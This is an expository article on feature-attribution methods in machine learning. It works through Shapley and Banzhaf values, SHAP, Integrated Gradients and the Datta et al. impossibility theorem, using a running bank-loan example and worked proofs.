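# Impossibility results for additive feature attribution in machine learning

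## Feature attribution and the fairness axioms it took from game theory

Feature attribution is a way of explaining what a machine-learning model does. A model takes inputs, called features, and returns an output such as a score or a decision. A feature-attribution method gives each feature a number, called its attribution, that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) list clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the areas where practitioners rely on these numbers.

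Many of the best-known feature attribution methods take their justification from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members earn together. Game theory supplies a short list of fairness axioms and a proof that exactly one rule satisfies them all. Since 2015, researchers have also proved that some sets of similar axioms are inconsistent, and that methods satisfying other, consistent sets do not give users the information they want.

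Suppose a bank's loan model uses two features of an applicant, a steady income ($x_1$) and a clean repayment record ($x_2$), each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model approves the loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both. Its formula is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the logical AND of the two inputs. It is a Boolean function, meaning that its inputs and output are always 0 or 1.

A local attribution explains one prediction. When the model approves a loan for an applicant with an income and a clean record, a local attribution divides the credit for the approval between those two features. This requires a baseline, a reference input for comparison. The natural baseline here is an applicant with neither property, whom the model refuses. A global attribution describes the whole function, for instance how much income matters to the model's decisions across all applicants. Local and global attributions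 can differ. The model refuses an applicant with a clean record and no income, just as it refuses the baseline applicant, so there is no difference to divide locally, although both features matter to the model as a whole.

### Cooperative games and four axioms

A cooperative game consists of a finite set $N$ of $d$ players and a value function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of players, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. Game theorists call $S$ a coalition and interpret $v(S)$ as what its members can earn together. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output, or some measure of its performance, when only the features in $S$ count as present.

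Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes two approaches to the question of who should get what. One is to predict the division the players would reach. The other, the axiomatic approach, is to state principles that a good division should satisfy and work out what follows from them. Lloyd Shapley took the axiomatic approach in 1953, and feature attribution inherited it from him.

Paying each player what the group would lose if that player left can require more than the group earns. In their course slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a game in which the full group earns 1 and every smaller coalition earns nothing. The group would lose 1 if any player left, so each player is owed 1, but there is only 1 to share. Another rule is needed to determine how the players split it.

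Player $i$'s share is written $\phi_i(v)$. Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the shares to sum to exactly what the group earned, so $\sum_i \phi_i(v)=v(N)$. For a model, the attributions must sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard this condition as part of the framing of the problem, since the aim is to apportion the whole difference.

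Feature symmetry requires that renaming the players renames the shares and changes nothing else. So two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares, because swapping their names doesn't change the game. The axiom expresses impartiality, in that only what players contribute may count. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player with $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, since someone who never adds anything has no claim to a payment. Likewise, a feature that the model ignores should get no credit.

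Shapley combined completeness and the dummy axiom into a single condition, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. If a set $T$ of players accounts for all the value, meaning that $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$ for every $S$, the shares within $T$ must sum to $v(T)$. Taking $T$ to be the set $N$ of all players gives completeness. If a player has no effect, adding that player to $T$ leaves the total unchanged, so the player's share must be zero.

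Additivity concerns two games with the same players. If $(v+w)(S)=v(S)+w(S)$ for every coalition, then

$$\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w).$$

If the same partners run a bakery and a café, each partner's total share should not depend on whether the accountant keeps one set of books or two. This is the least compelling of the four axioms as a principle of fairness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and they add that the sum of two games has no particularly clear meaning. Sundararajan and Najmi give a better argument for applying it to models. They point out that attribution forces a function into a linear form, so it makes sense to preserve whatever linear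 structure the function already has.

### The Shapley value

Shapley's answer is to average a player's marginal contribution over all orders in which the players can join:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order of all $d$ players. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after.

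For the approved applicant at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, let absent features take their baseline values. Then $v(\emptyset)=f(0,0)=0$, $v(\{1\})=f(1,0)=0$, $v(\{2\})=f(0,1)=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=f(1,1)=1$. Whichever of income and the record joins first adds 0, and the other adds 1. Each order has probability 1/2, so each feature gets 1/2.

The credit each feature receives depends on the baseline as well as the formula. If the same applicant is compared with someone who already has a steady income, the baseline $(1,0)$, the record receives the whole credit of 1 and income receives 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this function to argue that such disagreements need not involve an error, because each answer is valid for its own comparison.

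### Why the axioms leave only one rule

The uniqueness proof splits a game into simpler games in which the axioms fully determine each player's share. For a nonempty set $T$ of players, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns a payoff of 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition. The loan game above is $u_{\{1,2\}}$. In any multiple $c\,u_T$, a player outside $T$ never changes the payoff, so the dummy axiom gives that player 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Completeness makes the shares sum to $c$, so each member of $T$ must get $c/|T|$.

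Every game is a sum of such pieces. With $d$ players there are $2^d-1$ unanimity games, and a game has just as many free numbers, one for each nonempty coalition. It remains to show that the unanimity games are linearly independent, and Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, gives a short proof. Suppose $\sum_T \alpha_T u_T=0$ with some coefficients not zero. Choose a smallest set $T_0$ among those with a nonzero coefficient and evaluate the sum at $T_0$. Only sets inside $T_0$ can contribute there, and all of them except $T_0$ have coefficient zero. The sum is therefore $\alpha_{T_0}\neq 0$, a contradiction. So every game has exactly one expansion $v=\sum_T c_T u_T$, and additivity yields

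$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

If the bank instead approves anyone with either property, the game is $u_{\{1\}}+u_{\{2\}}-u_{\{1,2\}}$, and income and the record each get $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. The last step of the proof is to check that Shapley's formula satisfies all four axioms. Completeness, for example, holds because the marginal contributions in any single order add up to $v(N)$.

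Without additivity, other rules become possible. Kumar and colleagues consider one that gives nothing to dummies and splits the total equally among everyone else. Suppose that in one game player 1 contributes 1 and player 2 contributes nothing, and that in another player 1 contributes nothing and player 2 contributes 3. The rule gives $(1,0)$ in the first game and $(0,3)$ in the second. In the sum of the two games it gives $(2,2)$, but additivity would require $(1,3)$. Applied to a linear model, the rule would give the same attribution to every feature that has any effect, however large or small. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful attributions for linear models.

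Their objection concerns models that are not sums. For a product of $d$ independent features, each with mean zero, replacing absent features with their averages gives every coalition except the full set a value of zero. Each feature therefore gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its size. If two features have the values 1 and 10, each receives 5. Symmetry produces this even split because the game has a nonzero value only when both features are present, and that value does not show how large each one is. The axioms may divide the value fairly among the players and still produce numbers of little use to someone studying the model.

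Shapley's theorem is also a possibility result: one formula satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity on every game, so these four conditions alone can't lead to a contradiction. Any later theorem that derives a contradiction from a similar list must have at least one different premise. The 2015 theorem, for example, also assumes state symmetry, which requires that swapping the values 0 and 1 of a feature leave all attributions unchanged. Shapley's games distinguish presence from absence and have no such requirement.

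The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is compatible with Shapley's theorem for another reason. They prove that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, a user of a complete and linear method can in general do no better than random guessing when inferring how the model behaves near an input. This doesn't rule out the existence of such methods, and Shapley's theorem, which is about dividing a total, implies nothing about that inference.

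Whether the axioms single out one value also depends on the class of games they cover. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) shows that on certain restricted classes they do not, although a variant of one axiom restores uniqueness. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that applying the axioms to a particular game, its subgames, and the sums and differences formed from these is enough to fix that game's value. Anyone who claims that an attribution is "the only fair one" therefore needs to state both the axioms and the functions on which they hold.

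### The Banzhaf value gives up completeness

The Banzhaf value averages the same marginal contributions with equal weight on every set of other players:

$$\beta_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf value keeps symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity. With two players its weights are the same as Shapley's, so each feature in the loan example still gets 1/2. The two values differ when the bank also requires collateral. Each of the three features then changes the outcome for only one of the four subsets of the other two, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. These values add up to 3/4, although the output rose by 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

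The total can also be too large. If the bank requires income plus either a clean record or collateral, the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 5/4 instead of 1. Dividing each value by the sum gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which restores completeness here but differs from the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A rule that rescales this way keeps symmetry and the dummy axiom, so by Shapley's theorem it cannot also be additive.

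Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, mentions that many authors looked for a substitute for completeness that would single out the Banzhaf value. His own axioms keep symmetry and the dummy property, but replace additivity with a condition on marginal contributions and another on what happens when two players merge into one. In the three-feature loan example, if record and collateral become a single feature, its Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of their separate values of 1/4. Their separate Shapley values sum to 2/3, but the merged feature's Shapley value is 1/2. The choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values thus depends partly on whether it matters more that the attributions sum to the correct total or that grouping features doesn't change their combined attribution.

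### From games to models: SHAP and Integrated Gradients

None of this applies to a model until someone has said what $v(S)$ is. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. To explain the prediction at $x$, SHAP takes the Shapley values of

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

the average output over inputs $X$ that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. Here $v(\emptyset)$ is the overall average prediction, which one subtracts to obtain a game in the strict sense, so the attributions sum to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this choice as standard, though rival ways of turning a model into a game exist.

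Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income and, independently, half have a clean record. A model that approves only applicants with both then approves 1/4 of all applicants. Consider an applicant with a clean record but no steady income. If income is revealed first, the expected output falls from 1/4 to 0, and revealing the record changes nothing. If the record is revealed first, the expected output rises from 1/4 to 1/2, then falls to 0 when income is revealed. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives $-3/8$ for income and $+1/8$ for the record, which sum to $-1/4$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, both attributions would be zero.

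Lundberg and Lee also stated a uniqueness theorem that does not assume symmetry. It assumes completeness, zero attribution for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's attribution may not fall if its marginal contributions all rise or stay the same. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in which the model is the product of three features. Their attribution method always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and credits each with its marginal contribution. If all three features equal 1 in the input being explained but are very rarely 1 in the data, the last feature gets nearly all the credit. This method meets the three conditions but disagrees with the Shapley value, so the theorem needs symmetry.

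Integrated Gradients starts from functions of continuous inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature $i$ at input $x$ with baseline $x'$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's contribution to the change in output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these contributions sum to the total change, so the method satisfies completeness. For $f=x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, each feature receives $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$, which is also its Shapley value.

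Integrated Gradients is a version of a cost-sharing rule from game theory by Robert Aumann and Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the rule by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into $m$ small steps and treating each step as a player. As $m$ grows, adding the players in random order traces a path closer to the straight line between baseline and input. For smooth functions, each feature's total Shapley value then approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution.

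The choice of attribution method hardly matters for simple models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) proves that Integrated Gradients and several other methods return exact Shapley values for linear models with a zero baseline. The methods can give different attributions when features interact. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi report that Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley value with the same baseline attributes 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to 216, the function's value at that point, and both methods satisfy completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity.

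This does not contradict Shapley's theorem, because a game contains the model's output only at combinations of baseline and input values, while Integrated Gradients also uses the outputs in between. Sundararajan and Najmi note that for continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, so a uniqueness result needs further axioms. Lundstrom (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims made in 2017, and offers four replacements in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

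### Three meanings of "additive"

The word "additive" has three uses in this literature, and mixing them causes much confusion. One is the additivity axiom, which relates the attributions of different functions by requiring $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$.

Lundberg and Lee define an additive explanation of a single prediction as a formula $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The "additive" in SHAP's name refers to this form. The form alone restricts very little, since any list of numbers can serve as the coefficients. LIME, an earlier method, uses regression to fit such a formula to the model's outputs around one input, and the terms need not sum exactly to the prediction. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) criticises the additive structure behind Shapley analysis, which is a formula of this kind that ties the payoff of a set of features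 to their individual importances.

Completeness requires attributions to add up to the output, and is separate from the additivity axiom. Of the two properties, the Banzhaf value satisfies only additivity, and the equal split among non-dummies satisfies only completeness.

Published papers use the terms "additivity" and "linearity" inconsistently. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) calls completeness "Additivity" and the axiom about sums of games "Linearity". *Feature Importance* (2023) objects that importance should not be additive when features interact, but "additive" there refers to splitting a total among the features. The paper treats the rule for sums of value functions as a separate axiom, linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" to mean separable linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline.

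### Additivity over games and additivity over models

Even the additivity axiom has two versions. Shapley's applies to games, but a user of attributions would like additivity for models, meaning that the attributions for $f+g$ equal those for $f$ plus those for $g$. The Shapley value guarantees this only if $v_{f+g}=v_f+v_g$, where $v_f$ is the game built from $f$.

For SHAP the condition holds as long as both models take the same features and one uses the same input distribution throughout, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that one can therefore compute the attributions for a linear ensemble of models by combining those of its members. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) states the axiom directly for sums of models. This causes no problem in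 that paper, because its value function is an integral of the model and is therefore linear in the model.

Global attributions often use quantities that are not linear in the model. Kumar and colleagues trace one line of work that applies the Shapley value to $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains, and another that applies it to the variance of a function's output. SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey describe, uses the model's average loss, and *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses squared error. The Shapley value still satisfies the additivity axiom on the resulting games, but adding the games for two models generally does not give the game for the sum of the models.

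Variance makes the gap easy to compute. Let $v_f(S)$ be the variance of $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]$, the part of the output's variation that the features in $S$ account for. For two models,

$$v_{f+g}(S)=v_f(S)+v_g(S)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S],\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)\mid X_S]\bigr),$$

and the covariance term spoils additivity over models unless it happens to vanish, as it does when $f$ and $g$ depend on separate, independent groups of features.

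In the bank example, half of all applicants have a steady income. The rule $f=x_1$ approves exactly those with an income, and $g=1-x_1$ approves exactly those without. Each output has variance 1/4, so income gets a global attribution of 1/4 under either rule. The sum $f+g$ is the constant 1, which has zero variance, so income gets 0 rather than the 1/2 that additivity would require. A global measure that was additive over models and gave zero to features without effect would have to give income opposite attributions under the two rules, even though income decides every case under both.

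## Additivity, symmetry and the dummy axiom together force every attribution to zero

The two income rules at the end of the previous section, $x_1$ and $1-x_1$, can also be the same rule under two codings. If the bank changes its records so that 0 means a steady income and 1 means none, the formula for approving everyone with a steady income changes from $x_1$ to $1-x_1$, but the same people get loans. It seems natural to want income to matter equally under both codings. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) proved that if a method ignores how feature values are coded, is additive over functions and gives zero to features without effect, then it gives zero to every feature of every function.

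"Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory" aims to identify what drives a classifier from its outputs alone. Its test case is Google's display advertising, where the features are the gender, age band and language in a user's ad settings.

### Datasets and axioms

Each feature $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of possible values, which Datta and colleagues call states. Gender, for instance, might have the states male, female and other. A profile $a$ consists of one state for every feature, and $A$ is the set of all profiles. The researcher knows the output $v(a)$ for every profile in a dataset $B\subseteq A$. Outputs are rational numbers, and for a binary classifier they are 0 or 1. An attribution method takes the dataset and its outputs and returns a number $\phi_i$ for each feature. These attributions are global, so they do not explain a particular input, and they use no baseline.

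If every feature has two states and the dataset is complete ($B=A$), the outputs have the same form as a cooperative game, with the features of value 1 corresponding to the players who are present. The dataset model is more general because it allows more than two states and missing profiles.

Feature symmetry, which concerns the names of the features, is the same as before. State symmetry concerns the names of a feature's values, or states. If we permute one feature's states throughout the dataset and every profile keeps its output under its new name, the attributions of all features must stay the same. For example, recoding gender must not change the attribution for gender or age. Datta and colleagues combine the two requirements into one symmetry axiom.

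A feature is a dummy if any two profiles in the dataset that differ only in that feature have the same output, and the dummy axiom requires its attribution to be zero. Additivity applies to any two functions on the same dataset. The paper's Proposition 2.5 states that any method satisfying symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity assigns zero to every feature.

### The 2015 proof

The proof assumes a complete dataset and splits every function into multiples of singleton functions. For a profile $a$, the singleton function $u_a$ outputs 1 at $a$ and 0 everywhere else. In the loan example, $u_{(1,1)}$ is the AND rule, which approves only applicants with both an income and a clean record.

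Additivity reduces the whole problem to these functions. Since $\phi_i(v+v)=2\phi_i(v)$, and likewise for any number of copies, doubling or halving a function doubles or halves its attributions. The same reasoning covers every rational factor. Any function is a sum of singleton functions weighted by its outputs, so

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{a\in A}v(a)\,\phi_i(u_a).$$

State symmetry then makes $\phi_i(u_a)$ the same for every profile $a$. Swapping the states $a_j$ and $a'_j$ for each feature $j$ in which two profiles $a$ and $a'$ differ turns $u_a$ into $u_{a'}$. Each swap only renames states, so $\phi_i$ does not change.

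Now fix the states of all features except $i$, and add up the singleton functions for every state that $i$ can take. Writing $(a_{-i},b)$ for the profile $a$ with feature $i$ set to $b$, the sum is

$$w=\sum_{b\in A_i}u_{(a_{-i},b)}.$$

The output of $w$ is 1 if the other features match $a$, and 0 otherwise. Feature $i$ makes no difference to it. The dummy axiom gives $\phi_i(w)=0$, while additivity and state symmetry give

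$$0=\phi_i(w)=\sum_{b\in A_i}\phi_i(u_{(a_{-i},b)})=|A_i|\,\phi_i(u_a).$$

Hence $\phi_i(u_a)=0$ for every profile, and by the earlier formula $\phi_i(v)=0$ for every function.

For income in the loan example, the two singleton functions are $x_1x_2$ and $(1-x_1)x_2$. The first approves applicants with a clean record and an income, and the second approves applicants with a clean record and no income. Together they approve everyone with a clean record, so income is a dummy for the sum. By additivity and the dummy axiom, income's attributions under the two rules sum to zero. State symmetry makes them equal, so both are zero.

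Datta and colleagues argue by contradiction, starting from a singleton function with a nonzero attribution. They spell out the swaps for the states of the other features, but justify the swap for feature $i$ itself, which is the one that matters, only with the words "by Symmetry".

### The shortest case

A single feature with values 0 and 1 is enough for the contradiction. As with the two income rules, additivity and the dummy axiom make the attributions for $x$ and $1-x$ cancel:

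$$\phi(x)+\phi(1-x)=\phi(1)=0.$$

Swapping 0 and 1 turns $x$ into $1-x$, so state symmetry gives $\phi(x)=\phi(1-x)$. These two attributions also sum to zero, so both are zero, even though the feature alone determines the output.

The argument extends to any function $f$ of features with two values. Let $f^{(i)}$ be $f$ with the values of feature $i$ swapped. At every input, $f+f^{(i)}$ adds the outputs for both values of $i$, so it does not depend on $i$. Therefore

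$$\phi_i(f^{(i)})=-\phi_i(f).$$

Additivity and the dummy axiom thus imply that swapping a feature's two states reverses the sign of its attribution. State symmetry requires the attribution to stay the same, so it must be zero. For a feature with $k$ states, the sum of the functions produced by the $k$ cyclic shifts of those states again does not depend on the feature, so $k\,\phi_i(f)=0$.

These derivations don't rename features or relabel another feature's values. The proposition therefore doesn't need feature symmetry or the part of state symmetry that concerns the other features.

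One possible objection to the short argument is that it adds classifiers whose sum may not be a classifier. If $f$ approves anyone with an income or a clean record, then $f+f^{(1)}=1+x_2$, which equals 2 for applicants with a clean record. Someone who doubts that adding classifiers is meaningful could therefore reject the additivity axiom. The proof with singleton functions avoids this problem because it only adds functions that are never 1 at the same input, so every sum is again a Boolean function. For example, a rule that approves 300 kinds of applicant is the sum of 300 rules that approve one kind each.

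We therefore need to assume $\phi_i(f+g)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(g)$ only for Boolean functions with no approved profiles in common. Kumar and colleagues complained that the sum of two games has no particularly clear meaning, but this kind of sum has one, since it merges two lists of approved profiles that do not overlap. The three axioms still force every attribution to zero when we consider only classifiers, or only sums that make sense for them.

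### Why Shapley's theorem survives

Shapley's theorem is compatible with this result because its symmetry axiom, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls anonymity, concerns only the players' names. Datta and colleagues remark that state symmetry makes little sense in a classic cooperative game, since it would mean treating every coalition that includes player $j$ as if $j$ were absent, and every coalition without $j$ as if $j$ were present.

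In a model, the baseline determines which value of a feature counts as absent. For the AND rule $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, income gets $+\tfrac12$. Swap the values of income in the function, which gives $(1-x_1)x_2$, and keep the input and baseline where they are. If income joins first, the output stays at 0. If the record joins first, the output rises to 1, and income then brings it back down to 0. Income gets

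$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=-\tfrac12.$$

The two functions sum to $x_2$, so additivity and the dummy axiom require the two attributions to cancel, which they do. But the attributions are not equal, so the Shapley value with a fixed baseline violates state symmetry.

In practice, anyone who recodes income would recode the applicant and the baseline along with the model. The input then becomes $(0,1)$ and the baseline $(1,0)$, and income gets $+\tfrac12$ again. Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom of affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when the function, the input and the baseline all change units together, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Replacing $x$ by $1-x$ is also such a change of units.

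This joint recoding does not contradict additivity. The attribution for $x_1x_2$ now uses input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, while the attribution for $(1-x_1)x_2$ uses input $(0,1)$ and baseline $(1,0)$. Additivity relates attributions for the same input and baseline, so it does not constrain the sum of these two.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

Each of the three remaining axioms is necessary, because dropping the dummy axiom, additivity or state symmetry allows a method that satisfies everything else and whose attributions are not all zero. The table shows the attributions that three such methods give to the only feature of a one-feature model.

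| Method | $x$ | $1-x$ | Constant 1 | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | Dummy axiom |
| Signed Banzhaf value | 1 | −1 | 0 | State symmetry |
| Count of outcome changes | 2 | 2 | 0 | Additivity |

The sum of all outputs gives every feature the same number, $\sum_a v(a)$. It is additive, and no renaming affects it. It is also useless as an explanation, since a feature that the model ignores gets as much as any other. There is no better method available without the dummy axiom. Additivity and state symmetry make $\phi_i(u_a)$ equal to some constant $c_i$ for every profile, and so

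$$\phi_i(v)=c_i\sum_{a\in A}v(a).$$

Under additivity and symmetry, a given feature's attribution for a classifier depends only on how many profiles the classifier approves. These two axioms therefore remove all information about the feature's role before the dummy axiom sets $c_i$ to zero.

The signed Banzhaf value of a feature is the Banzhaf value computed directly from the model's outputs, with 0 meaning absent and 1 meaning present. It is therefore additive, gives zero to dummies and respects the renaming of features. Swapping 0 and 1 for another feature only reorders the terms of the average, so the value stays the same. Swapping them for the feature itself reverses the sign. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) defines the value more generally, for sets of features.

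These properties characterise the signed Banzhaf value up to a constant factor on a complete dataset of two-valued features. If swaps of the other features have no effect, $\phi_i(u_a)$ can depend only on whether $a_i$ is 1 or 0. The dummy axiom forces the two values to be $c$ and $-c$. By additivity, $\phi_i(v)$ is then $c$ times the difference between the total output over profiles with $a_i=1$ and the total over profiles with $a_i=0$, which is a multiple of the signed Banzhaf value. The swaps that Datta and colleagues write out in their proof are compatible with the signed Banzhaf value. Only the swap of the feature's own values forces $c=-c$, and hence $c=0$.

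Datta and colleagues proposed replacing an additive measure with the count of outcome changes, which is how often a change in the feature's state changes the classification. Both income rules score 2, one change in each direction, although their sum is constant and scores 0.

The last two methods in the table differ only in scale when the model is a monotone Boolean function, meaning that raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. Dividing the count by the number of profiles gives the feature's influence, the probability that flipping it changes the output. For monotone functions, influence equals the average signed change, according to the reference site Boolean Zoo. Under the AND rule, for example, both are 1/2 for income. The two methods disagree on a rule that approves applicants with exactly one of the two properties. Flipping income then always changes the decision, so its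 influence is 1, but half of the changes are upwards and half are downwards, so its signed Banzhaf value is 0.

Restricting the axioms to monotone models removes the conflict. Swapping the values of a feature makes a monotone function non-monotone, unless the feature is a dummy. State symmetry then never compares two different functions in the class, and the signed Banzhaf value satisfies all the axioms. The proposition therefore depends on the assumption that the class also contains the recoded versions of its models. This assumption fails for a lender that forces its model to treat more income as an advantage, as long as everyone agrees on which value means more income.

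### Missing profiles and unequal weights

The published paper assumes a complete dataset "for ease of exposition". Datta and colleagues add that their results extend to the general case, though the extension is sometimes non-trivial. An earlier preprint gives the proof of the proposition for an arbitrary dataset $B$, but defines the singleton functions on all of $A$. The proposition is false for some incomplete datasets, and the smallest counterexample has three profiles.

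Take two features with values 0 and 1, and a dataset with three of the four possible profiles. One of the three, the middle profile $m$, differs from each of the others in exactly one feature. If the dataset is $\{(0,0),(1,0),(0,1)\}$, the middle profile is $(0,0)$. Let $m^{(i)}$ be its neighbour with the other value of feature $i$, and define

$$\phi_i(B,v)=v(m^{(i)})-v(m).$$

On all other datasets, let every attribution be zero. This method satisfies the axioms:

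- It is additive, because a difference of outputs is additive and both functions in a sum share the same dataset and so the same middle profile.
- It gives zero to dummies, because $m$ and $m^{(i)}$ differ only in feature $i$ and therefore have equal outputs if $i$ is a dummy.
- It respects both symmetries, because any renaming of features or states carries the middle profile to the middle profile of the new dataset, and each neighbour to the corresponding neighbour.

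It is not zero. If the output is 1 at $(1,0)$ and 0 at the other two profiles, feature 1 gets 1.

The general proof fails here because swapping the values of feature 1 changes the dataset from $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. State symmetry then relates functions on two different datasets, and additivity does not allow one to add them. The missing profile serves as a reference point, much like a baseline, and moves with any recoding. On these three-profile datasets, the axioms determine the method up to a constant factor. An additive attribution that is zero whenever $v(m)=v(m^{(i)})$ must be a multiple of $v(m)-v(m^{(i)})$, and the symmetries make the multiple the same for both features and all four datasets.

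Datasets of this shape occur in practice. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez, 2024) analyses 17,565 records of people in car crashes, described by ten binary features. One feature records whether the car had an airbag, and another whether the airbag worked. A car without an airbag can't have one that worked, so only three of the four combinations are possible. The middle profile is a car whose airbag failed. Suppose a model using only these two features predicts death unless the airbag worked. The three-profile method sensibly gives $-1$ to a working airbag and 0 to having an airbag.

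The proof also works for a feature $i$ in an incomplete dataset, as long as whenever a profile is in the dataset, so are all profiles that differ from it only in $i$. Permuting the states of $i$ then maps the dataset to itself, so $\phi_i$ must be zero. An auditor who can query a model at will can easily produce such data. In the Google experiment, Datta and colleagues assigned simulated users all twelve possible combinations of two genders, three age bands and two languages. The proposition applies in full to data of this kind.

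Incomplete data can also force attributions to zero, for a simpler reason. If a bank's records contain only applicants with both features and applicants with neither, no pair of profiles differs in just one feature. Both features then count as dummies and get zero under the dummy axiom, even if the bank approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. Datta and colleagues mention the lack of such pairs in real data as a limitation of their measure and leave it to future work.

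The axioms can also allow nonzero attributions if the profiles have unequal weights. Datta and colleagues point out that the basic model implicitly treats all profiles as equally frequent, and they introduce a weighted version. Suppose 80% of applicants have an income. A method could take the average output with the feature at its more common value and subtract the average output at its rarer value, giving equal weight to all combinations of the other features. If the two values are equally common, it returns zero. This method is additive and gives zero to dummies. It also satisfies state symmetry, because recoding a feature swaps which label is more common and so leaves the attribution unchanged. Income gets 1 under the rule that approves people with an income, and $-1$ under the opposite rule in the same population. The two rules are no longer recodings of each other, because one approves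 80% of applicants and the other 20%.

Datta and colleagues note that attributing the output to states instead of features also avoids the impossibility. Such an attribution measures how much having an income affects the decision, rather than how much income matters overall. One additive example is the average output among profiles with a given state, minus the average output overall. Under the rule $x_1$ with a complete dataset, having an income gets $1-\tfrac12=+\tfrac12$ and having none gets $0-\tfrac12=-\tfrac12$. A recoding swaps the labels and the numbers together. The two numbers for income sum to zero, so one cannot get an attribution for the feature by adding them.

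### Whether state symmetry is a reasonable demand

The case for state symmetry is strong for a global measure of how much a feature matters. Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, argue that a variable's name and polarity should not affect its importance. In the rule $x(1-z)$, the two variables should be equally important, even though the output is 1 only when $x$ is 1 and $z$ is 0. Harder and colleagues also require that a variable which alone determines the output has importance 1, whether the function is $x$ or $1-x$. This requirement is incompatible with additivity and the dummy axiom, which together force the two importances to sum to zero.

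State symmetry is most natural for features whose values have no order, such as profession or species, because a positive or negative sign has no meaning for them. Davila-Pena and colleagues still use the axiom in their 2024 characterisation, but only when the features are not grouped by dependence. Within a group, they distinguish positive from negative dependence, and recoding one of two binary features would change positive dependence to negative or negative to positive.

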